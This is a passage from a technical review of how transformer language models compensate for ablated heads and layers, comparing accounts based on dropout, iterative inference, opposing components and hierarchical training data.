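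L10H7, the copy-suppressing head, has a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as the next head's. L10H0, the third name mover, has a slope of −0.055. Two backup heads, L10H1 and L10H6, hardly respond. The response of the tenth head, L11H10, first falls and then rises as the dose decreases, but becomes nearly linear when L10H7 is added to the core. This fits the earlier finding that the two negative heads compensate for each other.

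The smaller slopes in this test are not robust. When the researchers left the clean run out of the fit, two of the later heads no longer passed, while L8H10 passed even though it comes before the core and can't respond to it. Comparing the slopes with the weights gave a clearer result. The size of a head's slope had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the alignment between the core's output and the head's query weights. The correlations for key and value weights were not significant. Queries determine where a head attends, so this agrees with the evidence that name movers steer the attention of later heads.

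### One mechanism or several

Rushing and Nanda concluded in 2024 that compensation is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanistic explanation or follow simple rules. Ahmad and colleagues claim that it has one explanation, a coupling that exists before any ablation.

The noise isn't evidence against that claim. If a counterweight has a slope of −1 and we replace the core's activation with its value on a random text, the counterweight's contribution doesn't change when that text has a dose of +1, and rises by 2 when the dose is −1. The measured compensation looks erratic even though the unit follows an exact rule. Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation, which could explain some of their scatter. Nobody has tested this on ordinary text, where most sentences have no natural partner from which to compute a dose.

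Both accounts also describe neurons that oppose a head in the clean run and oppose it less after the head is removed. Ahmad and colleagues would call these neurons counterweights. Rushing and Nanda found that different neurons respond on different prompts, whereas Ahmad and colleagues found the same ones throughout their task. But the prompts in that task all ask for the same kind of verdict, and other predictions could have different counterweights.

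Normalization conflicts with the claim of a single mechanism. Rushing and Nanda attributed around 30% of a head's direct effect to it, and they found compensation even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no later unit could act as a counterweight. The 4.5% figure applies only to swaps, and Ahmad and colleagues say that any experiment that deletes the core would still need a control for rescaling. So even if every later unit follows the law, an ordinary zero ablation can involve a second mechanism.

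The accounts also differ on whether compensation is an artefact of unnatural internal states. Rushing and Nanda suspected that many cases might be. Ahmad and colleagues observed compensation with core activations inside the range of real inputs, which weakens that suspicion but doesn't rule it out. At dose −1, the core signals "false" while the rest of the network has processed a true statement, and that combination may never occur naturally.

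Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in scope. Rushing and Nanda studied every head in several models on large amounts of ordinary text. The evidence for the law comes from one task at one answer position, plus the ten heads in GPT-2 small. The 81 units were selected because they write readable words about truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about networks in general. Ahmad and colleagues also found that in models with two core neurons, many later units respond more when both are changed than when only one is, so a later unit may also depend on sources they didn't identify.

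Other experiments support the idea that the response is gradual. In the experiment on neighbouring layers, scaling one layer's contribution changed the next layer's opposition roughly in proportion. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers of GPT-2 small in stages, and the backup heads' response grew as more of them were removed. They could also find the backups without ablation, by ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers in ordinary runs. This ranking placed a backup above a non-backup head with probability 0.93, compared with 0.941 for their ablation method. This suggests that the backups are already active alongside the name movers, but a correlation can't show that one influences the other.

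Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six heads in the name circuit from their clean to their corrupted values. The interaction between each head and the rest of the network grew roughly linearly with how far its activations were moved. It was negative for the name mover L9H9 and positive for L8H6, which helps the name movers avoid the repeated name. Ahmad and colleagues regard their own slope as a related quantity, measured for one later unit at a time.

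A straight line doesn't prove that a unit was pushing against the core beforehand. In the construction by Gong and colleagues, the output contains $[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,]\,w$, and the backup $b$ has no effect while $q = 1$. If $q$ falls gradually, ablating $b$ removes $(1-q)\,w$ from the output. The backup's importance therefore grows linearly as $q$ falls, although it did nothing in the clean run and its activation $a_b$ never changed. A counterweight that reads the core does change its activation when the core changes. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether their units compute different activations after the intervention or whether later layers use the same activations differently. They also say that a general version of their claim would be false if some part had almost no coupling to the core in the clean run and became active only under ablation.

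## Why trained networks compensate

McGrath and colleagues find the Hydra effect surprising because it protects against the removal of heads or layers, which never happens in ordinary use, and because it seems to waste parameters. Either training somehow rewards networks that tolerate missing parts, or compensation is a side effect of computations that are useful for other reasons.

### Dropout

Dropout is the most obvious candidate explanation because it ablates neurons during training. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) to keep networks from overfitting small datasets. For each training example, they set each hidden neuron to zero with probability one half and updated the weights of the remaining network. After training, they kept all the neurons and halved their outgoing weights, because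 twice as many neurons were then active. Newer versions usually scale up the surviving activations during training instead.

A small example shows what this does to the weights. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 on every input, and the output $w_1 + w_2$ should be 1. Without dropout, all pairs of weights that add up to 1 are equally good, including (1, 0). With a dropout rate of one half and doubled survivors, the average squared error is

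$$(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 .$$

This is 1 for the weights (1, 0) but only 1/2 for (1/2, 1/2), and it reaches its minimum of 1/3 when both weights are 1/3. Dropout thus spreads a job over several neurons. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that detects vertical lines in handwritten digits. If dropout sometimes switches it off, other neurons have to learn to detect vertical lines too.

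Spreading a job this way produces redundancy rather than compensation. Dropout can also train a network to compensate, since later layers process many incomplete inputs during training and can learn to respond to them. But Hinton and colleagues argue that dropout makes each neuron useful "without relying on specific other hidden units to correct its mistakes". Erasure is a correction of this kind, so dropout should produce backups more readily than erasure. In Chinchilla 7B, however, much of the compensation came from weaker erasure.

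Redundant copies also take up room in a network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained small networks on a logic task with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. As the rate rose, the estimated number of distinct features fell by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks. The paper suggests that redundant copies of the important features crowd out the less important ones. If so, training without dropout would tend to discourage redundancy.

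### How far dropout protects a network

Dropout protects a network against ablation only up to about the dropout rate used in training. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained digit classifiers with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then zeroed more and more neurons in random order. Some networks were trained on the true labels and others on shuffled labels, which they had to memorize. Both kinds lost almost no accuracy on their training data until the share of zeroed neurons reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the memorizing networks.

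Morcos and colleagues argue that dropout encourages a memorizing network to make just enough copies of each piece of information to survive dropout at the training rate. For example, if three neurons hold the same information, a dropout rate of 0.3 removes all three only 2.7% of the time, but zeroing 60% of the neurons removes them all 21.6% of the time. The networks that had learned the true labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates, so their tolerance must have had another source.

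A network's tolerance to ablation may come from spare capacity. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 image classifiers with the same design on the same images, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that performed best on new images tolerated more ablation than the five that performed worst. The researchers' intuition is that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity than learning the structure in the data, so a random ablation is more likely to hit something that a memorizing network needs. This kind of tolerance doesn't require the network to hold copies of what was ablated or to compensate for its loss. The study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether later layers responded to the ablation.

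Some training methods increase tolerance to ablation without removing anything during training. *Batch normalization* rescales each neuron's values using their mean and spread over a batch of training examples, and image classifiers trained with it consistently withstood ablation better than those trained without it. In these networks, mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation, the opposite of the result for massive activations in Llama 2 7B.

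*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked compensation while fine-tuning GPT-2 small on the name task. Compensation for the name mover L9H9 grew steadily and then changed abruptly. The paper suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads caused the increase, but did not test this. Fine-tuning also strengthened the rest of the circuit. The paper measured compensation in logits, so if L9H9 itself contributed more, the measured compensation would have grown even if the percentage stayed the same.

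Dropout may well add to compensation in GPT-2, but Chinchilla 7B also compensates, and Google DeepMind trained it without dropout or random layer skipping.

### Accidental failures during training

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that accidental breakages during training act as a "natural dropout". If so, compensation would help during training even though it has no benefit when the trained network is used.

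Breakages probably have to be frequent for this to work. Gradient descent reduces the current error and does not prepare the network for future failures. In the construction by Gong and colleagues, the backup has no gradient while the main part works, so reducing the error neither strengthens nor preserves it. After a breakage, the remaining parts receive gradients that push them to take over. In the four-neuron network, after a single training step with $h_1$ held at zero, the output was no better with $h_1$ than without it.

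McGrath and colleagues list the conjecture among their open questions without proposing a test. One could save a network very often during training, look for moments when a head's contribution suddenly collapses, and check whether compensation for that head is stronger afterwards. A more direct test would be to train identical networks while deliberately breaking random heads at different rates. If the conjecture is right, networks with more breakages should compensate more. Skipping random modules during training made the image networks of Veit and colleagues only slightly more resilient to deletion, which is weak evidence against the conjecture.

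McGrath and colleagues also mention superposition as a possible explanation, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. They don't say how this would produce compensation.

### Layers that correct a running guess

Rushing and Nanda describe how compensation could arise without backup components. In their *iterative inference* hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional prediction, and each layer writes a change that reduces the remaining error.

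Suppose the right word's logit should reach 4, and each of three layers closes half of the remaining gap. The layers add 2, 1 and 0.5, for a total of 3.5. Without the first layer, the second adds 2 and the third adds 1, for a total of 3. The direct effect of removing the first layer is −2, but the total effect is only −0.5, because the later layers apply the same rule to a larger gap.

Rushing and Nanda imagine that, for a task such as copying a name, an early part of the network writes a signal that the task needs doing. The first head that can do the task does it and writes a signal that it is done, so later heads that could also do it contribute little. Removing the first head also removes the "done" signal, so a later head does the task instead.

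To look for such signals, they added a head's output back into the stream that the head reads, then ran the head again. When they added three times the output of L21H1 in GPT-2 medium, the head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added. They call such heads *self-repressing*. The hypothesis predicts this behavior for a head that reads whether its task is already done.

Normalization may account for part of this result. If the residual stream has length 10 and the added vector has length 6 at a right angle to it, the sum has length 11.7. Normalization then shrinks everything else the head reads by 14%. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the fall in direct effect comes from normalization. Other heads were *self-reinforcing*, with a direct effect that grew when their output was added back, and some showed a mixture of the two. The hypothesis doesn't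 predict self-reinforcing heads.

The backup heads of GPT-2 small seem to be ordinary name-copying heads that have little left to do on the name task because the name movers come first. On ordinary text, they sometimes copy names even when the network is intact. On the name task, they begin to copy names if they receive the stream that the name movers normally read.

The hypothesis doesn't fit every head. Networks don't seem to compensate for previous token heads or induction heads. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both do something so basic that the rest of the network always relies on it. The S-inhibition heads of the name circuit are also hard to explain, because they write information that the name movers need rather than a guess at the next word. A later layer that only corrects the guess would not supply that information.

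### Side effects

Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed models were repairing themselves on purpose. They changed their view after finding that normalization restores part of a lost logit, because dividing by a smaller number is not a response to damage. They also suspect that many other cases are artefacts of unnatural internal states, since training never shaped the network's behaviour in those states.

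The shuffled controls in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* did not reproduce the compensation. That result rules out only the simplest version of this explanation, because a network could still respond to unfamiliar states in a way that depends on their content.

Ahmad and colleagues trace compensation to parts of the network that already oppose one another in every ordinary run. They found the same responses in the base versions of their four models, so instruction tuning did not create them. If so, the question is why networks contain opposing parts. One plausible answer is that opposition is useful, just as copy suppression by head L10H7 helps GPT-2 small on web text.

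Some opposition may have no such function. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the slightly negative gates behind the damping between neighbouring layers shrink a direction by 10 to 47% per layer. This shrinking would offset part of an ablation's effect whether or not it helps the network.

### Structure in the training data

These explanations make different predictions about when compensation should appear, but most experiments examine only finished networks. Rohweder and colleagues measured compensation at regular intervals during training and changed the training data to find out what it depends on.

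Each sequence in their artificial data consists of several segments. One hidden variable has a single value for the whole sequence and influences a second hidden variable in each segment, much as a document's topic influences the subject of each paragraph. The last token of a segment depends on both variables, so predicting it well requires evidence from the other segments. A second, flat dataset has the same segments and similar surface statistics but no sequence-wide variable.

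If $z$ is the sequence-wide variable and $x_i$ the tokens of segment $i$, the best possible inference about $z$ has the form

$$\log p(z \mid x_1, \dots, x_m) = \log p(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i(z, x_i) - \log p(x_1, \dots, x_m),$$

where $e_i$ is the evidence from segment $i$. Suppose there are two equally likely values of $z$ and each of three segments favours the first by 3 to 1. The combined odds are 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. If a head that reads one segment is missing, the odds are still 9 to 1, or 90%. Rohweder and colleagues argue that training assigns different segments to different parts of the network, so that several parts support the same conclusion.

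Their theory goes further and predicts that removing one such part does not lower the correct token's score on average. It assumes diminishing returns, where each additional contribution adds less to the score, but that assumption alone doesn't imply this result. For example, if the score is the square root of the total evidence and two parts each supply 1 unit of evidence, removing one still lowers the score from 1.41 to 1, though this loss is much smaller than the 1 that a part would contribute by itself.

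The experiments support a link between this structure and compensation. When the researchers zeroed single heads, later layers compensated much more in networks trained on the hierarchical data than in networks trained on the flat data, where measured compensation stayed near zero throughout training. When they zeroed whole layers, the difference was weak and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers suggest that this is because a layer contains several heads, and the downstream effects of removing them partly cancel.

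They also trained larger language models on text from two artificial processes. One process chose each token based on the few tokens before it, and the other generated documents from nested grammatical rules. The model trained on the first kind of text developed no compensation, while the model trained on the second developed more than OLMo-1B, which was trained on real text. In the second model and in OLMo-1B, compensation first appeared in the deeper layers and by the end of training was concentrated in the middle layers, where McGrath and colleagues had found it in Chinchilla 7B.

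For these larger models, they measured only how a layer responds when the previous layer is missing. That response includes the damping between neighbouring layers, which Dam and Gopalakrishnan also found in OLMo-1B. But the model that did not compensate had the same architecture as the one that did, so the architecture alone does not produce the effect.

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchy is necessary, but their comparison doesn't establish this. The flat data lacks both a hierarchy and evidence about the same hidden variable in several places, and either difference could matter. Training networks on data that repeats the same evidence without any hierarchy would help show which one does.

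Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, give some reason to think that repetition is enough for a related kind of robustness. They trained small transformers without MLP layers only on intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers at test time. With 40% of the numbers corrupted, the larger network still gave the right continuation about half of the time. Any two neighbouring numbers in such a sequence reveal the rule, so plenty of evidence remains when some are corrupted.

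Further training on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted raised the share of corrupted numbers the network could tolerate from 40% to 90%, while accuracy on intact sequences barely changed. This training resembles dropout applied to the input, and the result shows that training on damaged data can add much to the tolerance that clean data already produces. Garg and Beck distinguish their problem from compensation after an internal ablation, because the damage is in the text and the whole network can deal with it.

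### An internal state that first harms and then helps

The account based on existing opposition leaves open why that opposition develops. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, watched it develop on the name task in Pythia models saved at many points during training. Early on, these models preferred the repeated name. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily.

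Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with either the state from a prompt that had a different name there or a random vector of the same size.

| Logit difference between the right and the repeated name, Pythia 160M | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | −0.753 | +3.790 |
| State from a prompt with a different name | +0.200 | −0.333 |
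| Random vector of the same size | +0.167 | −0.336 |

The same replacement raises the logit difference by 0.953 early in training and lowers it by 4.123 at the end. Substituting a random vector has almost the same effect, so the effect comes from destroying the original state rather than from inserting another name. It also changes sign between early and late training in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo-1B.

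The reversal happens because the model learns to copy the repeated name before it learns to suppress it. At step 2,000, 21 of its 144 heads work against the right name, and further tests showed that they copy the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages raises the logit difference by 0.804. L8H9, the head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name at the end of training, gives the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000, and 93% by the end.

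To test whether this head's late development matters, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final weights into the model at step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, about 35% of the improvement from the rest of training. In the 410-million-parameter model, the same procedure produced 68% of the corresponding improvement.

Training therefore added a part that counteracts a mistake of earlier parts, without anything having to break. The order fits both iterative inference and the idea that compensation is a by-product of useful opposition. However, Dahiya and Blondin can't say why copying develops first, and whether a suppressing head compensates for the heads it opposes depends on what it responds to. If L8H9 responds to the copied name in the stream, it should suppress less when the copying heads are missing, but if it responds to the repetition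 in the text, it would suppress "John" just as strongly without them.
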